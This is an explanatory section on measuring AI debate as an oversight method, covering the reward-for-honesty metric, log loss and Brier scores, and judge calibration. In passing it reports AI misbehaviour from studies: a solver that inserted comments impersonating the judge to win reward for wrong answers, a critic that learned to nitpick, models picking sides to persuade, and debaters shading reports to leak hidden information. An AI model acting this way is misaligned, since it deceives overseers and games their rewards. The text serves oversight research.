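In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, neither copy sees the other's current argument and neither has an advantage from going first. The run in which the AI defends the truth against its copy is then the same debate as the run in which it defends the false answer. If the judge gives the true answer probability *p*, the false answer gets 1 − *p*, and

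ASD = log *p* − log(1 − *p*).

When two copies of a model debate each other, the reward for honesty rises whenever the judge's probability *p* rises, so a researcher can compute the reward from *p* alone. In consultancy, no copy argues the other side, and *p*(false) can take any value regardless of *p*(true).

Suppose that a very suspicious judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 when the consultant defends it, and gives the false answer 0.1 when the consultant defends that instead. The ASD is log 3, or about 1.10, far above the 0.29 of the earlier example. But this judge rejects the true answer whenever an honest consultant argues for it. This judge and the earlier one both reach the right verdict half of the time, and the suspicious judge has the worse average log score, −0.65 against −0.57 (our arithmetic). Someone who needs an answer would not prefer the suspicious judge, but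 someone training the AI might, because honesty triples the probability the judge gives the AI's answer.

The logarithm also causes a practical problem. If the judge ever gives zero probability to the AI's answer, the score is minus infinity, and one such question can ruin the average. For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithm with the negative of the Brier score, a squared error that has a fixed limit. Their published ASDs go above 1, which fits the form of the score that adds the squared errors on both answers. In that form, the AI's score is −2(1 − *q*)², where *q* is the judge's probability for the AI's answer, and

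ASD = 2(1 − *p*(false))² − 2(1 − *p*(true))².

The example with 0.8 and 0.6 then gives 0.24, and the maximum is 2. For a simultaneous debate between copies, the formula simplifies to 4*p* − 2.

Even in such debates, the average ASD does not measure how well the judge judges. Suppose a judge favors the true answer in 80% of debates and reports 80% confidence every time. The average probability on the truth is 0.68, so the ASD is 0.72, and the judge's own score is −0.32. If the judge instead claims certainty every time, with the same verdicts, the ASD rises to 1.20 and the judge's score falls to −0.40 (our arithmetic). Overconfidence makes the judge a worse forecaster but widens the gap between what honest and dishonest debaters earn.

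### Predicting which side the AI will take

ASD gives the two sides equal weight, although an AI that can choose will presumably prefer the side with the higher reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore also report two expected scores. The expected agent score is the AI's average score, with each side weighted by how often the rewards would lead the AI to argue for it. The expected judge score averages the judge's score with the same weights. The parameter β sets how strongly the AI responds to the difference in reward, and they used β = 1.

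Under the usual exponential choice rule, each side's weight is *e* raised to the power of β times its score. With logarithmic scores and β = 1, the weights in the first example are 0.8 and 0.6, so the AI would be honest 57% of the time. Its expected score would be −0.35 and the judge's −0.52. At β = 0, the AI would pick sides at random, as in assigned consultancy, and the judge's expected score would be −0.57 (our arithmetic). OpenTrust does badly on this measure because an AI that gets the same score for both sides would lie half the time, and the judge would believe every lie.

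*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* provides some evidence on whether real models choose sides this way. The experimenters described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own, then asked the model which position it wanted to defend. Models tended to pick the judge's side. They were choosing sides to persuade, at least when the description indicated what would persuade the judge.

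### The 2025 benchmark experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers by listing mistakes that an AI might plausibly make, drafting at least three solutions, criticizing them and keeping the best.

The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge had no calculator, so that some agents would have an advantage beyond greater ability. The experimenters also tested an unaided judge, which saw no arguments, and a protocol they call propaganda, in which the judge sees only one side's arguments and cannot ask questions. The ranges in the table cover versions with two and four turns and, for consultancy,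 versions in which either party speaks first.

| Protocol | ASD | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 1.38 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Sequential debate | 1.37 to 1.39 | −0.16 to −0.15 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate scored highest on both measures, and consultancy scored far below the unaided judge. ASD also reflects what the judge already knows, which helps explain the unaided judge's high ASD. GPT-4o-mini could often solve these problems alone, and a judge that knows the answer will reward honesty over lying even without a protocol.

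Debate's lead over the unaided judge is smaller than it looks from the ASD scores. The formula 4*p* − 2 applies to an unaided judge too, since *p* doesn't depend on what the AI argues. The unaided judge's ASD of 1.24 therefore means an average probability of about 81% on the correct answer. If the debaters were copies of each other, the scores for the two simultaneous debates correspond to about 85% and 86% (our arithmetic). An accuracy of 85% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Using the same questions for every protocol makes the comparison more precise, but detecting a gain of four or five points still takes more than 100 questions.

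The gap between debate and consultancy is far too large to dismiss in this way, but it's doubtful how much of it comes from having an opponent. Like consultancy, propaganda has no opponent, yet its ASD was 1.23, close to debate's. Something else must separate propaganda from consultancy. One difference is the judge's questions, and another is the prompt. Propaganda agents received the debaters' instructions, which ask for a plausible interpretation that would make the assigned answer right, while consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. Another familiar objection is that a consultant who is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline.

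The two measures also give different results for propaganda in real data. The reward for honesty was about the same as with the unaided judge, but the judge's expected score was clearly worse. One-sided arguments would have this effect if they raised the judge's belief in true and false answers alike.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also fitted a line relating each protocol's ASD to the agents' expected scores. They concluded that debate makes truthfulness more attractive as agents become more capable and that consultancy doesn't. The slopes for debate were all positive, between 0.7 and 2.0. Two of the slopes for consultancy were negative and two were positive, ranging from −7.2 to 6.8. Propaganda had the steepest positive slope, at 12.1. With only five agent configurations, the lines are too unstable to support a conclusion about consultancy.

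An earlier experiment from the same project, *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* (2024), scored debates on 100 GSM8K questions by judge accuracy. Debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge and only slightly beat consultancy. It is unclear whether the new measure explains the more favorable result of 2025, because the earlier debates lasted a single turn, the agents and judges were mostly different, and nobody has published ASD and accuracy side by side for both sets of debates.

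Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiments as small and demonstrative, and they released software so that others could run more. They presented the benchmark at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. Recchia and colleagues cite the paper's critique of assigned consultancy, but the measure has not become standard. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, who conducted the two main 2026 studies of debate as a source of reward, instead evaluate the judge as a classifier of right and wrong solutions.

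### Lies on request and lies learned in training

ASD depends on the AI seriously trying to defend the false answer. If it argues half-heartedly, *p*(false) will be too low and the protocol will seem to reward honesty more than it does. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, a stronger argument for the false answer that raised *p*(false) to 0.8 would reduce the ASD to zero. Recchia and colleagues doubt that models always argue well for wrong answers on request, particularly after training that rewards truthful answers.

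*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* partly supports this doubt. Four models debated 145 moral and other subjective questions after the experimenters had measured their opinions on them. The models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed. However, when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance, so the models were evidently making an effort. They may be less convincing when they argue against their own beliefs. If so, part of a measured ASD reflects belief, and that part would shrink if a model came to believe its false answers.

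Training is the more direct test, because the model can try different lies and learn which ones work. Kenton and colleagues (2026) prompted their mathematics solver to give wrong answers and then trained it on the judge's votes. At first the solver complied, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. As training continued, it learned to ignore the prompt, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This happened with and without a critic, so both protocols must initially have rewarded the solver more for correct answers than for deliberate mistakes. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test, since a prompt is easier to override than dishonesty a model has learned.

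The runs without a critic also show why measuring ASD only at the start would not be enough. In the standard setting, the solver began inserting comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. These solutions earned high rewards even though their answers were wrong. Asking the untrained model to defend a wrong answer would probably not have revealed this tactic. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also note that the theory behind debate predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged, which tests on untrained debaters cannot establish.

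With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, but the critic learned to nitpick. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Its reward was one minus the solver's, however, so confirming a correct solution lowered its score, and it nitpicked just as it did under a prompt that asked for attacks. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. It improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A critic that knows the truth may therefore still get little reward for arguing for it. Measuring the reward for honesty should reveal this problem, provided the measure covers the critic as well as the solver.

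### What an average reward can hide

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want future work to report the worst ASD as well as the average. An AI that usually does better by being honest might still gain from lying on a few questions, and one of those might be about code with a hidden vulnerability. If 99 questions have an ASD of 1.5 and one has an ASD of −2, the average is still 1.47 (our arithmetic), but a capable AI could learn to lie only on the question with the negative ASD.

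An AI can also pursue other aims without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many honest arguments may win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. They analyze a mathematical version of debate in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation and the other may challenge any report. The judge tolerates small errors because it can only estimate the correct probability by sampling.

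A debater can use that tolerance to shade its reports slightly up or down according to a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Each report reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. Holland and colleagues derive this mathematically and don't test language models. ASD could not detect this shading because ASD depends only on the judge's probabilities for the two answers. The paper's partial remedy is to check for errors that persist in one direction across several rounds, which leaves less room for hidden signals but requires more work from the judge.

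## Scoring the judge's probabilities with log loss and Brier scores

If one judge ends a debate 51% sure of an answer and another ends it 99% sure of the same answer, both get the same accuracy score. But someone acting on these verdicts would probably double-check the first and not the second, so a mistake at 99% is much more likely to do harm.

Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities partly because they expected that some debates might become too complicated for the judge to settle, and they hoped the judge would then admit to being unsure rather than confidently pick the wrong answer. Probabilities also yield more data from each session than a single final verdict. The judges in the 2023 experiment gave new probabilities on every turn, so the team could estimate how much the judges learned per round.

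A badly chosen score gives judges a reason to report probabilities other than the ones they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score best than to predict the weather. He proposed a score for probability forecasts that removes this incentive.

### Two ways to score a probability

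Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer. Then

log loss = −log *p*.

Michael and colleagues used base-2 logarithms, so their log loss is measured in bits. A judge who assigns the correct answer a probability of 100% loses nothing, a judge who assigns it 50% loses one bit, and a judge who assigns it 25% loses two. Many researchers leave out the minus sign and report log *p* as a score, so the numbers are zero or negative and higher is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a report later turned into a journal article (2007), traces this score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

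The Brier score uses the squared error instead. For a question with two answers, the usual modern version is

Brier score = (1 − *p*)²,

averaged over questions. It runs from 0 for a judge who is always certain and right to 1 for a judge who is always certain and wrong. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors on every possible outcome. With two answers, the wrong answer has probability 1 − *p* when it should have had 0, so its error is the same size, and the total is 2(1 − *p*)².

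The two-sided version runs from 0 to 2, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.5 on it, compared with 0.25 on the one-sided version. A Brier score of 0.3 is therefore considerably better than 50/50 guessing on the two-sided version but somewhat worse on the one-sided version. Researchers in this field use both versions, since the published results of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues fit the two-sided form.

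Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, or 0.44 by saying 20%. The one-sided version halves these scores to 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22.

### Why honest reports score best

Gneiting and Raftery call a score proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

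Suppose the judge believes that answer A is correct with probability *q*, but reports *p*. If A is correct, the judge scores log *p*, and if the other answer is correct, the judge scores log(1 − *p*). The judge's expected score is therefore

*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, the slope of this expression with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The slope is positive when *p* is less than *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is greater. So the expected score is highest when the judge reports exactly what it believes. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the units of the score.

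For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The judge's report affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from the judge's own uncertainty and remains even when the judge reports honestly.

Some intuitively appealing scores fail this test. Suppose a researcher scores judges by the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for saying 70%, but 0.70 for saying 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn against this kind of linear score, which rewards exaggeration.

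Judge accuracy is itself a scoring rule of this family. Gneiting and Raftery call it the zero-one score and show that it is proper but not strictly proper. A judge that is 70% sure of an answer has the same expected accuracy whether it reports 51%, 70% or 100%, so accuracy neither rewards nor discourages exaggeration. On a similar problem in language model testing, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis which found that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards models for guessing rather than for expressing uncertainty.

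For questions with more than two answers, log loss is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the true outcome (McCutcheon, 2019, *In favor of logarithmic scoring*). Suppose two judges each give the correct answer 50%, but one puts the rest on a single wrong answer and the other splits it equally between two. Their log losses are the same, but their Brier scores, summed over all three answers, are 0.5 and 0.375 (our arithmetic). In a debate with two answers, this difference disappears because the probability of the correct answer determines the probability of the other one.

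Properness matters for scoring the judge, who reports a belief. A debater is trying to change that belief, so a developer can choose the debater's reward on other grounds. Arnesen and colleagues tried several rewards when they trained their debaters. When the reward was the judge's confidence, an increase from 1% to 2% added only as much reward as an increase from 50% to 51%. When it was the logarithm of that confidence, the same increase added as much as one from 50% to 100%. The model trained on the logarithm won 41% of its debates against the model trained on plain confidence, so the researchers chose plain confidence, even though it would have been a poor way to score the judge.

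### Comparing an overconfident judge with a coin flip

Two hypothetical judges each answer 8 of 10 questions correctly. One always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, and the other always gives 99%. A third judge has learned nothing and always gives 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Mean log₂ score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 80% | 80% | −0.72 | 0.16 |
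| Always says 99% | 80% | −1.34 | 0.196 |
| Always says 50% | 50% on average | −1.00 | 0.25 |

The 80% judge ranks first on both scores. The 99% judge ranks below the judge who learned nothing on log loss, but above that judge on the Brier score. The rankings differ because of the 99% judge's two wrong verdicts. Each gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, which means a log loss of 6.64 bits, while the Brier penalty for any mistake is at most 1.

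A judge who is right 80% of the time and always states the same confidence does worse than a coin flip on log loss once that confidence passes about 96%. The same judge beats a coin flip on the Brier score even at complete certainty, where the score is one minus accuracy, or 0.20. Any judge who always claims complete certainty beats a coin flip on the Brier score if its accuracy is above 75% (our arithmetic).

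Which ranking is more sensible depends on how people use the probabilities. Each user might accept an answer only if the judge's probability for it exceeds some threshold *t*. Someone who needs an answer for a pub quiz might accept anything above 50%, while someone about to let an AI system delete a database might insist on 99%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that a proper score is equivalent to a weighted total of the losses such users suffer by relying on the judge. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while log loss gives it a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50% (our arithmetic).

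Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which is a good argument for using it if people plan to use debate for high-stakes decisions. However, a few such mistakes can dominate the average, and most debate experiments with human judges have only a hundred or so sessions in each condition. The Brier score is less sensitive to rare confident mistakes but usually gives a steadier comparison in small samples. Researchers can easily report both, since they use the same recorded probabilities.

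### Probabilities at or near zero

Researchers who keep log loss, rather than switching to the Brier score as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did, need a way to handle probabilities of zero. A common method is to clip the probabilities, raising any below a small floor to that floor and lowering any above one minus the floor to that upper limit.

The choice of floor can determine the result. A judge who is right on 8 of 10 questions and reports 100% confidence every time gets a mean log₂ score of −1.34 with a floor of 1%, −1.99 with a floor of 0.1%, and −3.99 with a floor of one in a million (our arithmetic). A log loss computed with clipping therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the floor and how many verdicts reached it.

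Clipping also slightly weakens the incentive for judges to report their exact probabilities. If probabilities are clipped to between 1% and 99%, a judge who is 99.9% sure gets the same score for reporting 99%, 99.9% or 100%. No report has a better expected score than the judge's true probability, so the score remains proper, but it is no longer strictly proper for judges who are nearly certain.

Experimenters can prevent extreme reports by limiting the probabilities judges may enter. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study could enter at most 95%, so their log loss on any one judgment could not exceed 4.32 bits. With a limit of 99%, the maximum would be 6.64 bits. Log losses from studies with different limits therefore can't be safely compared, even when the judges read the same kind of debate.

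### The log scores of the 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The penalty doesn't depend on which probability the judge reports, so the score is still strictly proper. A chart on the judge's screen displayed the score that the current probabilities would earn if either answer turned out to be correct. The team paid judges by the hour, so the score affected only their position on the leaderboard.

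The penalty was meant to keep debates from continuing until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would have removed their advantage over the judge. Michael and colleagues set it at 0.05 so that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from another round that raised their confidence to 92%. If the judge's confidence is accurate, that increase raises the expected log₂ score from about −0.47 to −0.40 (our arithmetic), a gain slightly larger than the penalty. Judges still tended to stop too early. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after a single round. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing, an effect they had not allowed for when setting the penalty.

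The paper gives average scores, average numbers of rounds and the information gained per round, measured as the rise in log₂ *p* from the judge's first probability to the last. We calculated the last two columns of the table. One removes the length penalty by adding back 0.05 for each round, and the other gives the score judges would have earned if they had always stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy.

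| Condition | Average score | Rounds | Bits gained per round | Log₂ score without the penalty | Log₂ score if confidence equaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | 2.7 | 0.09 | about −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | 4.0 | 0.01 | about −1.04 | −0.83 |
| AI debate | −1.20 | 3.8 | 0.00 | about −1.01 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | −1.16 | 4.2 | 0.01 | about −0.95 | −0.72 |

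The scores without the penalty are approximate because the paper describes *t* as both the number of times the judge continued and the number of turns taken. If the first round carried no penalty, each of these scores should be 0.05 lower, but the information gains suggest that it did carry one. A judge who starts at 50% has an initial log₂ score of −1, so judges in human debate gained about 0.24 bits in total, or 0.09 per round, which matches the published figure. The same calculation matches the published figures for both AI conditions. For human consultancy it gives −0.01 instead of 0.01, possibly because the paper averaged the gains session by session.

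Michael and colleagues point out that the average judge in every condition except human debate would have scored better by answering 50% at the start, which earns −1. The penalty accounts for much of the shortfall. Without it, AI consultancy scores slightly above −1, and AI debate and human consultancy score slightly below. Although judges in these three conditions were right 74% to 80% of the time, their probabilities scored about the same as answering 50% to every question.

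A judge can be right most of the time and still score worse than one who always says 50%, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than it rewards confident successes. Compared with saying 50%, a judge can gain at most one bit by being right but loses 5.64 bits by being wrong at 99%. Making up for one such mistake takes more than five correct verdicts given with complete certainty. A judge who is right 78% of the time and always says 95% would score −1.01, the same as our estimate for AI debate. The real judges varied their confidence between sessions, so this is only one pattern that would produce the observed average, but any such pattern must include a good deal of misplaced confidence.

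The judges' verdicts still contained useful information. Someone who knew that judges of AI debates were right 78% of the time could ignore their stated confidence and give each verdict a probability of 78%. This would score −0.76, a gain of 0.24 bits per session over a coin flip. The judges lost this gain by overstating how sure they were. The loss from overconfidence was smallest in human debate, at about 0.12 bits, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 in the other conditions (our arithmetic).

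In this experiment, the log score ranks the four conditions in the same order as accuracy does, but it makes the three below human debate look worse. Even human consultancy is 24 points above chance on accuracy, while only human debate is clearly better than an uninformed judge on the log score.

About 0.07 of the 0.35-point difference between human debate and human consultancy comes from the penalty for longer sessions. The remaining gap of roughly 0.28 could depend on very few verdicts. If four consultancy judges who had put 99% on the wrong answer had put it on the right one, the consultancy average would have risen by about 0.28, almost closing the gap. Those four changes would have raised accuracy by only four points, less than half the difference in accuracy (our arithmetic). The paper reports no margins of error for the average scores. Gneiting and Raftery caution more generally that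 average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of cases, which these did not.

### Getting probabilities from a language model

A human judge can simply type a probability. When the judge is a language model, the researcher has to choose how to obtain the probability, and different methods may give quite different values for the same model and debate.

One source of the judge's probabilities is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. If the researcher arranges the prompt so that the next token must name the winning debater, the probabilities of the two names show how strongly the model favors each. If the model gives 0.60 to one name, 0.20 to the other and the rest to irrelevant tokens, the researcher can rescale these to 75% and 25%. Researchers often can't do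 this, because most deployed models don't expose their token probabilities (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026).

The method is also poorly suited to judges that reason in writing before they decide. Such a judge may state its choice before it formally names the winner, and the token probability will then be close to 100% however doubtful the reasoning was. Some researchers average over the whole response instead. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the geometric mean of all token probabilities as one of its baselines, but that figure also depends on how predictable the model's wording is.

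Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any model, but models tend to give high, round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidences were between 80% and 100% and most were multiples of 5. Under log loss, a judge that rarely goes below 80% receives a large penalty whenever it is wrong. Asking the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each reduced the problem in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Researchers also have to choose how to word the question. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compares prompts that ask how confident the model is with prompts that ask how likely its answer is to be correct, on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100.

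*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence did worse under proper evaluation, while token probabilities still performed well. It proposes combining the two. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits, and the researcher can average over the possible numbers instead of using 95. If the model gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and was certain of the 5, the averaged confidence would be 92% (our arithmetic). This gives a finer scale than the few round numbers that models usually state, but it again requires access to token probabilities.

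With repeated sampling, the researcher asks the judge for a verdict many times and uses each answer's share of the votes as its probability. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment used eight votes per solution, which allows only nine different probabilities, including 0% and 100%. If a judge votes for the correct answer 20% of the time, all eight votes will be wrong in about 17% of cases (our arithmetic), and the log loss in those cases is infinite unless the researcher clips the probability. More votes reduce this problem but cost more. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations* reports tests in which sampling methods cost about four to seven times as much as asking for an answer alone. Repetition also doesn't correct a consistent bias, as the majority votes in Khan and colleagues' consultancies showed.

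The evidence on which source of probabilities is best is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews three earlier comparisons. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another favored token probabilities for less common questions, and the third found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that which source appears best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the model's answers are the same. For newer models, the evidence leans somewhat against stated confidence. *Binary Agreement* cites 2025 results in which models trained with reinforcement learning, as many recent ones are, gave poor confidence estimates that were usually worse than their token probabilities.

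*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to say which kind of confidence they tested, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. In a debate experiment, the judge's log loss depends on both the model and how its probabilities are obtained. Which kind of confidence matters also depends on how the probabilities will be used. A person who reads the judge's report sees only the confidence it states, while a developer who trains debaters on the judge's verdicts can use token probabilities if the model exposes them.

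Arnesen and colleagues needed probabilities for training and found that GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident when they asked for them directly. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts that human judges had assessed in experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Each transcript came with the judge's verdict and a confidence between 50% and 100%. They trained the model to write both, but got the best-calibrated results by using the token probabilities of the two debaters' names instead of the confidence it wrote. These probabilities had clustered near 0% and 100% before fine-tuning and were spread out afterwards.

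Log loss probably explains why this worked. Fine-tuning normally adjusts a model to reduce its log loss on each token of the training text, and the debater's name was one of those tokens. Since log loss is strictly proper, the model does best by giving each name the probability that a human judge would choose it. This differs slightly from the probability that the answer is correct, since Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong.

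A judge that gives good probabilities on one set of transcripts may not do so on another. The fine-tuned judge was trained on transcripts in which the consultants were either people or GPT-4 models. At first, it sided with Arnesen and colleagues' own, much smaller consultant only 36% of the time, rather than about half. They suspect this was because their model was either less skilled or unlike the consultants in the training data.

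## Calibration curves and accuracy at different levels of confidence

A poor log loss or Brier score may mean that the judge learned little from the debate, or that the judge learned a lot but was overconfident. Researchers distinguish the two by comparing the judge's confidence with how often the judge is right. A judge who learned little needs better debaters or more rounds, whereas a developer can correct an overconfident judge's stated probabilities afterwards.

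A well-calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when stating 70% confidence, 90% of the time when stating 90%, and so on. To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence and plots the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. A judge is overconfident where the points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The table shows a hypothetical judge's verdicts in 100 debates.

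| Stated confidence | Debates | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 (55%) | none |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 24 (80%) | 5 points underconfident |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points overconfident |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of debates in each bin:

ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.09.

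ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so this judge's underconfidence in the middle bin doesn't cancel the overconfidence in the top one. The ECE is therefore larger than the 6-point difference between the judge's average confidence (81%) and overall accuracy (75%). The bins also show that the judge was no more accurate at 95% confidence than at 75%, which can't be seen from the ECE alone.

### Calibration without information

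A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that the judge learned anything from the debates. A judge who ignores every debate, gives each of the two answers a 50% probability and picks one at random will be right half the time, so the ECE is zero.

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to divide the Brier score into parts that separate calibration from information:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

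To compute the parts, call one of the two answers A and group together the debates in which the judge gave A the same probability *f*. Let *o* be the share of debates in a group in which A was correct, and let *m* be the share over all debates. Then

- reliability is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all debates,
- resolution is the average of (*o* − *m*)², and
- uncertainty is *m*(1 − *m*).

A high reliability term is bad, despite its name, because it means that the judge's stated probabilities were far from the actual frequencies. Resolution is high when the judge's probabilities separate the debates in which A is correct from those in which it isn't. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and equals 0.25 when A is correct half of the time.

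The formula follows from the expected Brier penalty derived in the previous section. Within one group, the average penalty is (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). The average of the first term over all the groups is the reliability. The average of the second term is *m*(1 − *m*) minus the variance of *o*, and that variance is the resolution.

The next table applies the formula to several invented judges, assuming that A is correct half the time and that each judge does equally well whichever answer is correct.

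| Judge | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right 80% of the time, always says 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Right 80% of the time, always says 99% | 0.19 | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.1961 |
| Right 80% of the time, always says 55% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.2225 |
| The judge with three bins | 0.09 | 0.0120 | 0.0725 | 0.1895 |

The judge who always says 50% has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score. The three judges who are right 80% of the time have the same resolution because they learned the same amount, and they differ only in the confidence they reported.

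Two judges can have the same accuracy and ECE but differ in how useful their confidence is. One judge might report 75% confidence after every debate and be right 75% of the time. Another might be certain and right in half of the debates, and report 50% confidence in the rest and be right in half of those. Both have an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of zero, but the second judge's resolution is twice as high (0.125 compared with 0.0625), and people who rely on that judge can tell which verdicts to trust.

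### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins affects the ECE. Putting all 100 verdicts of the judge with three bins into a single bin would lower the ECE from 0.09 to 0.06, because underconfidence and overconfidence would partly cancel. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it. With one verdict per bin, accuracy in each bin is either 0% or 100%, so a perfectly calibrated judge who always says 80% would have an ECE of 0.32.

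Small samples cause a similar problem. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 20 verdicts at 75% confidence, 15 should be correct on average, but 13 or 17 would not be unusual, and either would create a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Since ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors, chance variation raises it. For a perfectly calibrated judge whose verdicts were spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, the expected ECE would be about 0.07 with 96 verdicts and 0.06 with 154 (our arithmetic). It would be lower if most verdicts were close to certainty, where accuracy varies less by chance.

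### Overconfidence in the 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues computed ECE with bins ten percentage points wide. For the judges' final probabilities, ECE was 0.11 in human debate, 0.16 in AI debate and 0.17 in both kinds of consultancy. Human debate had the most sessions, so chance should have inflated its ECE the least, but by the estimate above this would account for only about 0.02 of the difference. All four figures are imprecise because each condition had only 76 to 154 sessions.

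Judges in every condition were overconfident when they stated confidence of 90% or more. In human debate, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that good calibration at high confidence remains difficult.

At confidence levels below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. Lowering all of the judges' probabilities in human debate would not correct their calibration, because it would make them more underconfident in the middle of the range.

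Michael and colleagues drew their calibration curves from the probabilities that judges gave on every turn, not just the last, to get more data for each bin. On this measure, AI debate had the lowest ECE of the four conditions. They attribute this to how often judges in AI debate gave probabilities between 50% and 60%, a range in which judges were better calibrated than elsewhere.

Murphy's formula shows why this is no achievement. A judge who has learned nothing and says 50% is automatically calibrated, and judges in AI debates gained an average of 0.00 bits of information per round. A protocol that leaves judges undecided for longer will therefore tend to have a lower ECE when researchers count every turn. The extra data are also less informative than they appear, because all the probabilities from one debate concern the same question and answer. The 87 AI debates, at 3.8 rounds each, contributed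 roughly 330 probabilities (our arithmetic).

### Discarding the doubtful verdicts

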